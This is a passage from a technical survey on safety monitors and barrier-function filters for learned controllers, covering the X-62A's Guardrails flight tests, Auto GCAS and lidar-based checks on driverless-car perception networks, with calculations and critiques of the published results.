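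Pilot takeover also has a weak point. In the Have Leash design, the pilot's request for control goes through the same monitor that operates the safety trips, and the monitor signals the switch to change over. A fault in the monitor could therefore delay or block both an automatic trip and a manual takeover. To prevent this, the monitor must select pilot control whenever it has a fault, but this works only for faults it can detect in itself. An undetected fault would still affect both protections, which is a good reason for a separate disconnect. Kohler describes the pilots' ability to disengage the agent on the X-62A as independent.

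A wrong status display can be dangerous even if the switching works. If the monitor has switched control to the pilot but the display shows the network in control, the pilot may not realise that nobody is flying the aircraft. If the display shows the pilot in control while the network is still flying, the pilot may try to fly and be alarmed when the aircraft does not respond.

Interventions can also come too early. Sensor noise near a limit can cause a trip when the aircraft is safe, and a pilot who doesn't know the automatic limits well may end a test that was going as planned. The analysis includes unnecessarily ended tests among the losses, partly because repeating a test exposes the crew to the risk of another flight. Its remedies are to train the network to stay away from the limits despite noise and to brief the pilots on those limits before every flight.

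STPA gives no probabilities, so it can't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Hobbs and colleagues say designers must still decide what rates of false alarms and missed hazards are acceptable. Many of their requirements end with an instruction to follow a contingency plan, and they acknowledge that writing those plans is a substantial task. The analysis is most useful for examining connections. It led the team to add six types of signal to their diagram, including a warning to the pilot if the filter's commands stop arriving.

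The method was also used before a real flight in July 2023, when neural networks flew an XQ-58A, a large military drone (Bowers and Thomas, 2024, *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*). The XQ-58A has no cockpit, so no one could take over from on board.

### Auto GCAS, a layer that supervises the pilot

A human pilot backs up the agent on the X-62A, a role that Auto GCAS, the ground collision avoidance system from the first section, plays for human pilots on ordinary F-16s.

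Auto GCAS is designed to prevent the main cause of death among F-16 pilots, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The company, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA worked on the problem for nearly three decades. Flight tests with an F-16 began in 2009, and the system entered service in late 2014. The company credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The page lists installations in 2019 and 2020 as still planned, so the present total may well be higher. It gives no count of unnecessary pull-ups, which is needed to judge how well the system avoids false alarms.

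The recovery pull is 5 g, well below the 9 g an F-16 can sustain, and the pilot can override it. The system waits until the last moment to act because its designers ranked avoiding interference above preventing collisions.

A simplified calculation shows why waiting limits false alarms. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees at 250 metres per second loses about 210 metres of height in a 5 g pull-up, ignoring the time needed to roll and build up the load. It also loses 125 metres for each second before the pull-up starts. With 1.5 seconds to spare, the designers' chosen limit, the system would act at about 400 metres above the ground. With five seconds to spare, it would act at about 840 metres. A pilot who planned to level off at 300 metres would have to start pulling up at about 510 metres, so only the five-second system would interrupt that dive. A pilot who is still diving at 400 metres has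 probably lost consciousness or not noticed the ground.

The late start leaves little room for error. In the same dive, if the stored terrain map showed the ground 190 metres too low, that error alone would use up the whole 1.5 seconds. The system therefore needs precise navigation, detailed terrain data, and an accurate model of how the aircraft will perform in the recovery.

A related system, Auto ACAS, prevents collisions between aircraft. In a 2015 test programme, a conventional automatic controller flew the aircraft that later became the X-62A into formation. According to Hobbs and colleagues, Auto ACAS recorded when it would have intervened but could not take control, and the safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding a collision. A trial like this can reveal false alarms without interrupting a flight, but it can't show how the aircraft would respond to a real intervention.

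## A barrier function filter tested in flight on the X-62A

Guardrails, the filter mentioned in the previous section, takes control away gradually and returns it as the danger recedes, whereas the X-62A's safety trips take control away all at once. When the X-62A flew with Guardrails in September 2024, a human pilot gave the commands and deliberately tried to break through the limits. No learned controller took part, so the case for using the filter with one rests on theory and simulation.

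### How fast a safety margin may shrink

Guardrails belongs to a family of methods that use control barrier functions. The designer chooses a measure h of the plant's state that is positive where the plant is safe, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. For an altitude floor, h could be the height above the floor. The filter then limits how fast h may fall:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes in state x under the command u. Like σ in the microgrid's barrier certificate, α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The aircraft is therefore not allowed to descend when it is at the floor.

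The function h is a control barrier function if every safe state has at least one available command that satisfies the inequality. The microgrid's certificate had to satisfy its condition under the backup alone. Here any command that satisfies the inequality will do, so the filter can look for the one closest to what the pilot or the learned controller wanted:

minimise |u − u_des|² over all available commands u that satisfy the inequality

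In the usual models of aircraft and robots, ḣ depends linearly on the command. The filter therefore minimises a squared distance under linear constraints, which is a quadratic programme, a standard problem with fast solvers. For a single inequality and no limits on the command, *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the solution. The filter pushes the command in the direction that raises h fastest, just far enough to satisfy the inequality.

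Suppose a pilot could set the vertical speed directly and α(h) = 0.2h, with height in metres and time in seconds. At 200 metres above the floor, the filter limits descent to 40 metres per second. It passes a commanded descent of 30 unchanged and reduces one of 60 to 40. If the pilot keeps commanding 60, the height above the floor halves about every 3.5 seconds but never reaches zero.

### Limited control power

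A real aircraft cannot change its vertical speed instantly. Suppose it can accelerate upwards at no more than 10 metres per second squared. At 1,000 metres above the floor, the rule permits a descent of 200 metres per second, but levelling off from that speed takes 200²/(2 × 10) = 2,000 metres. The pilot could obey the rule and still be certain to go through the floor. Height alone is therefore not a control barrier function for this aircraft.

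A better measure subtracts the height needed to level off. If z is the height above the floor and w the speed of descent,

h = z − w²/20

The command u is now the upward acceleration, and h changes at the rate w(u/10 − 1). With the same α, the inequality becomes

u ≥ 10(1 − 0.2h/w)

When the aircraft is at 700 metres and descending at 100 metres per second, h is 700 − 500 = 200, so the aircraft must accelerate upwards at 6 metres per second squared or more. If the pilot commands no acceleration, the filter supplies 6. At the same speed, the required acceleration would be zero at 1,000 metres and the maximum of 10 at 500 metres. It never exceeds 10 in a safe state, so a suitable command always exists.

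This formula works because the example has only two state variables. The aircraft model in Guardrails has eight, and nobody has a comparable formula for it near a boundary on the map. An earlier filter, in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, had proofs for its model but did not formally account for limits on the aircraft's commands. Its designers suggested the backup set method as a possible remedy.

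### Measuring safety by simulating a turn

The backup set method replaces the missing formula with a simulation. The designer supplies the safety measure h, a backup manoeuvre, and a small backup set of states in which that manoeuvre can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. A second measure, h_b, is positive or zero inside the backup set. From the present state x, the computer simulates the manoeuvre for a time T. Write φ(θ, x) for the simulated state after θ seconds. Singletary and colleagues define the implicit measure as

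h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ(T, x)), min over 0 ≤ θ ≤ T of h(φ(θ, x)) }

The first term tests whether the simulated path ends in the backup set, and the second is the smallest safety margin along that path. In the altitude example, a full pull-up from 700 metres would level off 200 metres above the floor, the same margin the formula gave. If the backup pulled up at only 8 metres per second squared, it would need 625 metres and the margin would be 75 metres.

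Their first theorem concerns the set S of all states with h_I ≥ 0. If the backup set lies within the safety limits and is invariant under the backup manoeuvre, then the same is true of S. The theorem also requires that h, h_b and the backup's commands change without jumps. The proof uses the simulated path, which from any state in S stays within the limits for T seconds and ends in the backup set, where the aircraft can remain. A few seconds into the manoeuvre, the aircraft has only the rest of that path to fly before it reaches and stays in the backup set, so its state is still in S.

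A computer can check the simulated path only at separate moments. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this does not strictly prove the path is safe between those moments, though designers can sample more often or add a margin.

The jet's backup manoeuvre is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, in whichever direction is shorter. The turn takes the aircraft away from a geofence, a boundary it must not cross, and holding altitude keeps it between the altitude floor and ceiling. If g is the acceleration due to gravity, a steady turn at speed V and bank angle φ* needs a load of 1/cos φ* g and has a radius of V²/(g tan φ*). At 200 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the load is 2 g, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres and the half-circle takes about 37 seconds.

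The published description of the backup set is less complete than the theorem requires. Singletary and colleagues describe it as the states in which the turn is complete, and their example formula for h_b tests only the heading, which can be right even when the aircraft is diving. They also give a controller that could perform a similar turn, but omit the details of the one that flew. Van Wijk and colleagues prove that a stricter set is invariant for the same kind of aircraft model. In their set, the aircraft circles at a steady bank and height, and the whole circle clears the geofence by a fixed margin.

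### Blending in place of optimisation

A quadratic programme can use h_I as its safety measure, but it needs gradients to work out how each possible command would change h_I. Finding them means calculating how a small change in any present state variable would alter the whole simulated path. For a model with n state variables, this adds n² equations to the n that describe the path itself, so the jet's eight-variable model would need 72 in all.

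Guardrails avoids this by mixing the pilot's command k_d with the backup's command k_b:

k = (1 − λ)k_d + λk_b, with λ = e^(−β max(0, h_I))

The blending parameter λ is close to 0 when the margin is large, leaving the pilot in control, and reaches 1 when the margin is zero, giving the backup full control. The constant β sets how early the filter begins to act. The computer only has to run one simulation to find h_I and then take a weighted average of the pilot's and the backup's commands. If both commands are within the aircraft's limits, their average is too.

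The second theorem is that S is invariant under the blended command. To leave S, the aircraft would have to pass through a state where h_I = 0. In that state λ is 1, so the backup has full control, and by the first theorem it keeps the aircraft in S. The proof uses only the value of h_I, so the filter needs no gradients.

The drawback of this saving is that λ does not depend on whether the pilot's command is dangerous. In the altitude example with β = 0.01 per metre, a margin of 200 metres gives λ = 0.14. If the pilot commands no acceleration, the blend supplies 1.4 metres per second squared, much less than the 6 that the quadratic programme would require. The backup's share rises as the margin shrinks, so the blend remains safe in theory. But close to a boundary it also changes harmless commands, such as flying along a geofence. Guardrails is therefore not a safety filter in the strict sense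 of altering a command as little as possible.

### From a racing drone to a jet

The blended filter was first shown to work on a small aircraft. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) ran it on a 10-gram microcontroller aboard a drone. The filter ran once every 2.5 milliseconds and took about 350 microseconds each time, or about 14 per cent of the control period. They report that the quadratic-programme version typically needs a desktop-class processor to run in real time.

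In one test, the pilot flew the drone towards a geofence at 104 kilometres per hour and kept pushing towards it. The drone began to brake 15 metres away and stopped 1.7 metres short. In another, the drone was 70 metres up and the pilot sent no commands, as if the radio had failed. The drone fell at up to 60 kilometres per hour and came to rest 1.8 metres above the ground, above the half-metre floor set for the test. The backup braked the drone and, if it was too close to the boundary, moved it away. A backup that only stopped the drone could have left it stuck at the edge, where λ is close to 1 and the pilot has almost no control.

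Singletary and colleagues give no update rate or computing time for the jet, and the drone figures are only a rough guide. The drone could stop in about a second, so its simulation could be short, whereas the jet takes more than half a minute to fly a half-circle. The jet model is simpler, however, and may allow longer time steps. Without a worst-case execution time, nobody can say what share of a control period the filter needs on an aircraft's computer.

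### Fourteen tests with a hostile pilot

The jet flew five times with Guardrails between 9 and 20 September 2024 and completed 14 planned trials. The flights were a collaboration with the Air Force Test Pilot School. To the designers' knowledge, no control barrier function had flown on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft before. Guardrails received the pilot's pitch and roll commands, converted the pitch command into a requested load, and sent its own load and roll-rate commands to the flight controls.

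The simplest trial limited the load on the aircraft to between 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot pulled hard on the stick and requested far more than 4 g. For this limit, Guardrails clipped requests to the allowed range rather than using blending. That would be enough if the aircraft responded as smoothly as the model predicts, but the real response overshot, and the measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g. This did no harm because the aircraft can sustain 9 g. A margin or a better model of the response could keep the load within the limit.

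For the altitude trial, the team set a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then descend through the floor. The aircraft stayed within both limits, and λ stayed below 1, so the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot turned away from a limit, λ fell quickly.

The pilot had less control in the geofence trial. The aircraft flew straight at the boundary, and Guardrails banked it until it was flying parallel to the boundary. For about 25 seconds the pilot commanded aggressive rolls towards the forbidden side, but λ stayed close to 1, so the commands had almost no effect.

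Other trials tested several limits at once. In one, the pilot approached the geofence while descending towards the floor, and Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees. Holding altitude at that angle takes about 3.9 g, just under the 4 g limit. The pilot turned away, regained control, and banked hard the other way to try to cross the geofence again. During this second attempt, the aircraft reached the floor. The pilot pulled up hard, and Guardrails allowed the climb but held the commanded load to 4 g. In a ten-minute trial, the pilot tried several times to break the limits but never crossed the geofence or the floor.

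Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 trials, despite the small excesses in load. They plot the margins to the floor and the geofence but give no numbers for the closest approaches. The sample is small, as with the 21 dogfight flights, so 14 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### Oscillation, lost speed and an imperfect model

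When the pilot pushed against the altitude limits, the aircraft bounced gently up and down. As the pilot pushed down, the margin shrank and λ rose, so the backup pulled the aircraft up. The margin then grew, λ fell, and the pilot's push took effect again. A more forceful backup, or a blending function that gave the backup more control near the limit, would reduce the oscillation. The team wanted the pilot to keep enough control there, so they chose neither.

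Van Wijk and colleagues found stronger oscillations when they simulated a hand-tuned blend on an aircraft near a geofence. Control switched back and forth between the pilot's side and the backup, and the aircraft rolled from side to side. They propose calculating the smallest λ that satisfies the barrier inequality at every sampled point of the simulated path. Because λ is the only unknown, each point gives a minimum value for it, and the largest of these is the answer, so the method needs no solver. In the altitude example, λ would be 0.6, which produces the required 6 metres per second squared. For the eight-variable model, the method needs 24 equations instead of 72. The method removed the oscillations in simulation, but it still applies one λ to all commands, so it cannot leave the roll to the pilot while the backup controls the pull-up.

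The drone study found the opposite problem in a simulated pendulum. When the designers tuned both filters to let the pendulum approach its limit quickly, the quadratic programme oscillated and the blend did not. Whether a filter causes or cures chatter depends on its tuning and on how aggressive the commands from the controller above it are, which may explain why engineers disagree about it.

The jet also lost speed rapidly in some trials. The model leaves out changes in airspeed, and none of the limits in the trials covered airspeed, so Guardrails could keep the aircraft inside the geofence while it slowed dangerously. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wing meets the air. They also found that the filter began to act relatively far from the altitude floor, which restricts the pilot more than necessary.

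Both theorems apply to the model, which treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. Singletary and colleagues cite research on drones and walking robots in which filters designed with much simpler models worked on the real machines. Those results make the approach plausible for a jet, but they don't measure the model's error during a hard turn.

Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, address one kind of model error, which comes from constants whose true values are unknown, such as mass or drag coefficient. Their filter estimates these constants during operation, calculates how far the true path could differ from the simulated one, and adds that distance to the required safety margin. The margin can grow exponentially with the length of the simulation. If the model's speed could be wrong by 1 metre per second and any existing error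 could grow by 10 per cent a second, their formula would allow for an error of 17 metres after 10 seconds and 536 metres after 40. A filter that simulates a long turn may therefore have to act very early. They have tested the method only on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers.

### From a human pilot to a learned controller

Singletary and colleagues present Guardrails as a supervisor for AI controllers as well as human pilots. A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is a reasonable stand-in for a bad controller, and the invariance theorem does not depend on who gives the commands. The theorem does assume that the commands vary continuously with the state. A network that chooses between a few fixed actions, like the ACAS Xu networks with their five outputs, violates this assumption.

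Unlike the pilots, a neural network can change its command in every control period, which might excite the oscillations seen near the altitude limits. A network trained with the filter in place could also come to depend on its corrections, as the microgrid group's pendulum networks did. Finding out whether either problem occurs would require flights in which Guardrails filters a neural network's commands.

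### Filtering or switching

The main argument for filtering is that it lets a controller work close to a limit for a long time, as the jet did along the geofence. A safety trip would have ended that trial at the first attack. Hobbs and colleagues compared switching with filtering on a simulated vehicle accelerating towards a wall. The switch allowed full acceleration until the last moment and then braked at full force. The quadratic-programme filter intervened more gradually and kept the vehicle slightly further from the limit.

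An engineer can verify a switch with a threshold and a fixed manoeuvre more easily than an optimisation solver. Van Wijk and colleagues also note that certification rules may prohibit solving a large optimisation problem in flight. Blending needs no solver, but the engineer still has to verify the simulation and the backup, as with a switch based on simulation.

A switch also makes clear which controller is in command, whereas a blend can produce a manoeuvre that neither controller would produce alone. If the pilot turns left to avoid an obstacle straight ahead while the backup turns right, an equal blend keeps the aircraft flying towards the obstacle. The theorem still holds because the backup gains full control before the last chance to turn, but by then the aircraft has lost safety margin that either turn would have preserved.

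The choice also depends on why the controller is near the limit. A filter is useful when the controller is working correctly and needs to fly there. If the controller is faulty, it should not keep partial control, but Guardrails, like the pendulum's switching rule, would repeatedly return control to it. A latched switch below the filter could disconnect the controller after the filter has intervened a set number of times.

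## Obstacle detection in driverless cars, checked by simple lidar geometry

Guardrails could keep the X-62A inside a geofence because the team had set the boundary in advance, but a driverless car has to find most of its obstacles while it drives. Its perception software, usually a set of neural networks, turns data from cameras, lidar and radar into a list of nearby objects. Later stages use that list to plan and check the car's commands.

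Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 26 metres away, and the network has missed the wall. A stopping-distance check finds nothing on the network's list of obstacles, so it passes the command to hold speed, and the car hits the wall even though the check worked correctly. Commercial systems also check the planned path, but those checks don't help if they use the same list.

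*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes four fatal crashes between 2016 and 2019 with public investigation reports. In three of them, the software did not detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash barrier's cushion in the car's path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her. Four crashes involving older systems are weak evidence of how often this happens today, and the paper cautions that the missed detections were not necessarily the cause. But in all four, a check on commands would have lacked the obstacle information it needed. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) includes this dependence on perception in a risk model. Some of its experiments assume that the driving software and its safety monitors fail at a rate of 0.001 when perception has failed, and 100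 or 1,000 times less often when it has worked.

### What a collision check needs to know

Perception networks do much more than a collision check requires. A car has to recognise a cyclist to predict where the cyclist will go, but it can avoid hitting an object without knowing what it is. Perception Simplex, from an Illinois group that includes Lui Sha, reduces the task to finding how far away each obstacle is and which line on the road the car must not cross.

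If the software overestimates the distance to an obstacle, the car may brake too late, so this error needs a firm limit. Underestimating the distance is less serious because it makes the car brake early. The car can also ignore anything completely hidden behind a detected obstacle, because it would have to hit the nearer one first.

Older algorithms that engineers can analyse can handle this smaller task. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) chose one called Depth Clustering, which processes lidar data without a neural network.

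### Two beams on an obstacle

A rotating lidar on the roof sends out a vertical fan of laser beams. On an empty, flat road, the lower beams hit the ground at increasing distances, and a line from one hit to the next is level. An obstacle interrupts this pattern. Depth Clustering works outwards, measuring the slope between each pair of neighbouring hits. If the slope changes by more than a threshold, 10 degrees in this study, it marks the point as part of an obstacle.

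The algorithm provably detects an upright obstacle if two beams hit it, one above the other. The slope between those two hits is 90 degrees. If s is the slope from the last ground hit to the lower hit on the obstacle, the slope changes first from 0 to s and then from s to 90. At least one of these changes is 45 degrees or more, well above the 10-degree threshold. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the algorithm detects it only if s exceeds 10 degrees.

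The guarantee therefore depends on height and distance. With beams 0.3 degrees apart, neighbouring beams are 26 centimetres apart vertically at a distance of 50 metres, so any obstacle at least 52 centimetres tall must catch two of them. At 25 metres, 26 centimetres is enough. Bansal and colleagues calculate the exact minimum for a given lidar, which jumps up and down as different beams come into play, and draw a straight line above it:

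y ≥ ax + b

The algorithm detects any obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy a condition with parameters a and b, which depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. Further derivations cover sloping surfaces, gaps under an obstacle, changes in the slope of the road and small range errors.

The guarantee also has conditions. Each beam must return a measurable signal from the first solid thing it hits, which fog, dust or a very dark surface can prevent. The obstacle must be wide enough to catch a beam, about 18 centimetres at 75 metres for the lidar in the study. At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle, so the roof lidar cannot cover the first 6.7 metres. The proof covers only the separation of ground from obstacles. The full algorithm then groups points and filters out noise, and the filtering could in principle delete a real obstacle.

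The group tested the full algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from a public dataset recorded by Waymo's cars. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, and an automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. After inspecting these by eye, the team attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to one vehicle that the algorithm had detected in two pieces, which left no misses. This is encouraging, but the team judged the doubtful cases itself. The same vehicles also appear in frame after frame, so the evidence is weaker than 7,565 separate trials would provide.

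### From a detection range to a top speed

Perception Simplex runs this detector beside an ordinary driving system, in this case Baidu's Apollo 5.0. Whenever the detector or Apollo's network updates its list of obstacles, the safety layer checks each lidar obstacle against the network's list. The safety layer applies the brakes if the list doesn't cover an obstacle that could collide with the car within the time the car needs to stop.

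The brakes help only if the detector finds the obstacle early enough. Let D be the distance at which detection is guaranteed, minus a safety margin, a the braking deceleration and L the computing delay. A car at speed v travels vL before it starts to brake and v²/(2a) while braking. Setting the sum equal to D gives the highest safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

For their simulated car, Bansal and colleagues assume braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.01 seconds and obstacles at least 0.75 metres tall, about the height of a saloon car's rear. The lidar has a nominal range of 100 metres, but its 32 beams are so widely spaced that it is guaranteed to detect such an obstacle only within about 21 metres. The maximum safe speed is therefore 17.71 metres per second, or 64 km/h, at which the car travels 0.2 metres during the delay and 20.9 while braking, a total of 21.1 metres.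 A car at 108 km/h would need about 60 metres to stop, and so would need a lidar with more closely spaced beams.

The assumed delay is optimistic, because the worst measured times for the detector and the fault handling add up to 48 milliseconds, which would reduce the safe speed to 17.4 metres per second. Weather affects the safe speed far more. The group's rule of thumb is that lidar range falls to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. The safe speed is about 12 metres per second with a range of 10 metres, but the detector cannot work with a range of 1 metre, because this lidar's lowest beam first reaches the road 3.9 metres ahead.

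The team ran 2,400 simulations with starting speeds from 5 to 40 metres per second and a stationary vehicle 10 to 100 metres ahead. In a third of the simulations, the team deleted the vehicle from the network's list. Below 17.71 metres per second, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked fully and immediately, so the only collisions were ones that braking could not have prevented. Above that speed, the car with the deleted obstacle crashed more often than the one that braked immediately.

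The guarantee covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away, not a car that cuts across. The layer also corrects only missed detections, not bad planning after an obstacle is detected. If a deer jumps into the road and the network misses it, the safety layer brakes. Once the network detects the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues defend this because the driving system may have a reason not to brake, such as avoiding a worse collision with another vehicle.

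### Asking for a new plan before braking

Stopping for every missed obstacle is safe, but it ends the journey even if the car could have driven around. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, let the two layers exchange information. The first link sends the safety layer's constraints, such as the position of a missed obstacle, back to the driving system:

1. The driving system proposes an action. If it satisfies the constraints, the car carries it out.
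2. If not, the safety layer sends the constraints back and asks for a new action.
3. If the new action satisfies them, the car carries it out.
4. If it does not, the safety layer applies its own safe action, which is controlled braking.

The safety theorem depends on three assumptions. First, the check never accepts an action that breaks the constraints, though it may reject some that satisfy them. Second, the car starts in a set of states that it stays in whenever the safety layer chooses its actions, and those actions satisfy the constraints. Third, the safety software operates within its stated conditions, such as clear air for the lidar.

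The proof covers the three actions the algorithm can return. The algorithm returns the first or second proposal only if that proposal has passed the check, so the proposal satisfies the constraints by the first assumption. The safety layer's own action satisfies them by the second assumption. The driving system can therefore propose anything without making the result unsafe, as with Black-Box Simplex.

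This proof covers a single decision. Under the second assumption, the car is sure to stay in the invariant set only when it takes the safety layer's own action. For the proof to cover a whole journey, the check must also confirm that each accepted proposal keeps the car in that set. The request for a new plan also needs a time limit.

### A learned lane detector inside the safety layer

The second link goes in the opposite direction and is the disputed part of the design. The lidar detector has no information about lanes, so Perception Simplex may brake for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex gives the safety layer the neural network's estimated lane boundaries. The safety layer then brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores any others.

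According to Bansal and colleagues, safety standards prohibit this use of unverified output in a safety layer, because a fault in the layer above could then disable the layer meant to catch it. They argue that it is acceptable if the lane detector is independent of the obstacle detector, meaning that neither uses the other's output, directly or through other components. They draw the software as a graph in which faults spread along the arrows with certain probabilities:

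- f₁ is the probability that a lane fault leads to an unsafe action by the car
- f₂ is the probability that a missed obstacle does, if nothing intervenes
- f₃ is the probability that a lane fault disables the safety layer's response

The probability of an unsafe action then depends on which parts are faulty:

| Faulty part | Network alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
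| Lane detector only | f₁ | f₁ | f₁ |
| Obstacle detector only | f₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Both | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | f₁ | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ |

The second row shows the guarantee, which still holds with the lane link. The third row shows the link's drawback. With made-up values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 for f₁, f₂ and f₃, two simultaneous faults lead to an unsafe action in 55 per cent of cases with the network alone, 10 per cent with Perception Simplex and 46 per cent with Synergistic Simplex.

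The group argues that neither design promised safety with a faulty lane detector. A car that misjudges its lane can drift into oncoming traffic whatever the safety layer does, so they treat correct lane detection as a precondition, like working brakes. That is a fair description of the theorem, but when the lane estimate is wrong, Synergistic Simplex may fail to brake for a missed obstacle that Perception Simplex would still brake for. The paper's remark that the link introduces no new failure modes is hard to reconcile with the third row of its own table.

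Under a further theorem, the safety layer must not use anything that feeds into the obstacle detector, because a fault in a shared input could corrupt both the detector and its check. The test system comes close to breaking this rule. Its driving network, TransFuser++ (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023, *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*), uses one encoder to combine camera and lidar data into a shared grid of features, and derives both the lane markings and the vehicle positions from that grid. Neither output feeds the other, so they count as independent under the paper's definition. But a fault in the encoder can reach the obstacle detector directly and the safety layer through the lane estimate.

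### Sixty runs with a parked obstacle

The team tested the lane link in CARLA, a driving simulator, in daylight and clear weather with no other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each of three systems drove ten times towards an obstacle in its own lane and ten times past one in the neighbouring lane.

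| System | Collisions, own lane | Routes completed, own lane | Routes completed, neighbouring lane | Average time when completed (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 |
| Synergistic Simplex (lane link only) | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 |

No system hit the obstacle in the neighbouring lane. The rise from one completed route to seven is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only ten runs each. It may overstate the practical benefit, though, because a run ended once emergency braking had stopped the car, whereas a real car might have been able to move off again. More importantly, the team assumed correct lane estimates throughout, so the experiment measured the lane link's benefit without testing the double fault in which the link could cause harm.

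TransFuser++ cannot accept external constraints, so the team tested the first link separately in the nuPlan simulator. The car completed the route in 29 of 39 runs (74 per cent) by changing lanes before it reached the braking zone. The paper gives no result for the same planner without the link, so its contribution is unclear. Nobody has yet shown both links working in one car.

### When small miss rates multiply

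The argument for a second detector is usually a multiplication. If each of two detectors misses one obstacle in 1,000, and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the formula for misses that are related. If each detector misses with a small probability p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then both miss with probability of about

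ρp + p²

If each detector has a miss rate of one in 1,000, a correlation of only 0.01 between their misses raises the rate at which both miss from 1 to 11 per million. A correlation of 0.6 raises it to about 600 per million, so the second detector would catch only four in ten of the first detector's misses.

In tests on small image classifiers, pairs of networks trained on the same images had error correlations of 0.71 to 0.74. Training each network on different images reduced this to between 0.57 and 0.66, and changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. Some images are hard for every network. Giving the networks different views of the same object lowered the correlation more, but did not make their errors independent. These were toy tasks, such as recognising handwritten letters, so the figures do not carry over to cars. A geometric algorithm and a neural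 network work so differently that their errors are probably less correlated than those of two networks.

To apply the same arithmetic to the lane link, suppose the obstacle detector and the lane detector each fail in one encounter in 1,000, with f₂ and f₃ as before. Without a safety layer, missed obstacles lead to 500 unsafe actions per million encounters. Perception Simplex reduces this to zero within its conditions. With the lane link, a missed obstacle gets past the safety layer only if the lane detector fails too. This adds 0.4 unsafe actions per million encounters if the faults are unrelated, 4.4 if their correlation is 0.01, and 240 if it is 0.6. A correlation of 0.6 is probably too high because lane and obstacle detection are different tasks, but the two detectors share an encoder, and Bansal and colleagues report no measurement of the correlation.

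Detectors that work in completely different ways can still fail together if they depend on the same conditions. Suppose one encounter in 100 happens in fog, where two detectors each miss one obstacle in ten, independently of each other, and neither ever misses in clear air. Each then has an overall miss rate of one in 1,000. Multiplying those two rates suggests that both would miss together in one encounter in a million, but they do so in one in 10,000, a hundred times more often, because all their misses happen in fog.

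Cars have many such common causes of failure. TransFuser++ and the lidar check use the same lidar, and the Synergistic Simplex tests assume that all sensors work. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) surveys faults in cameras, lidar and radar, and lists several that affect all three, including dirt on the protective window, mounts shifted by vibration, and wrong time stamps. It also describes combinations that are hard to recognise as faults, such as an unsteady lidar scanner in fog, which produces moving blind spots that look like ordinary variation in the scene.

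Engineers disagree about how much it helps to use different types of sensor. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) assumes that the errors of different sensing systems are roughly independent. It accepts that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argues that they make the camera miss objects and the lidar report objects that aren't there. Lidar does report false objects in fog, but the Illinois group estimates that it also loses most of its range, so both sensors can miss the same distant car.

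To show directly that two detectors together miss fewer than one obstacle in a million, a tester needs about three million encounters without a joint miss. If the detectors are independent, testing each one separately on about 3,700 encounters would be enough. But Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as the direct test, so separate testing saves data only if engineers have some other reason to believe the detectors are independent.

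### How false alarms add up

Extra layers reduce misses by giving the car another chance to brake, but each one also adds a chance to brake for nothing. If each of n layers raises a false alarm with probability q, and any of them can stop the car, the total is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, or about nq when q is small. Three detectors that each miss 1 per cent of hazards and raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of clear stretches, all independently, would give these results:

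| The car brakes if | Misses per million hazards | False alarms per million clear stretches |
|---|---|---|
| One detector, used alone, reports an obstacle | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Any of the three does | 1 | 29,701 |
| At least two of the three do | 298 | 298 |
| All three do | 29,701 | 1 |

When detectors' errors share a cause, the detectors are more likely to miss the same obstacle, but they produce fewer false alarms in total. If the same dust cloud triggers all three detectors, for example, the car brakes once instead of three times. Making detectors more different therefore protects against misses but tends to increase unnecessary braking. Majority voting limits both, but it would defeat the purpose of Perception Simplex, in which one simple detector must be able to overrule the network.

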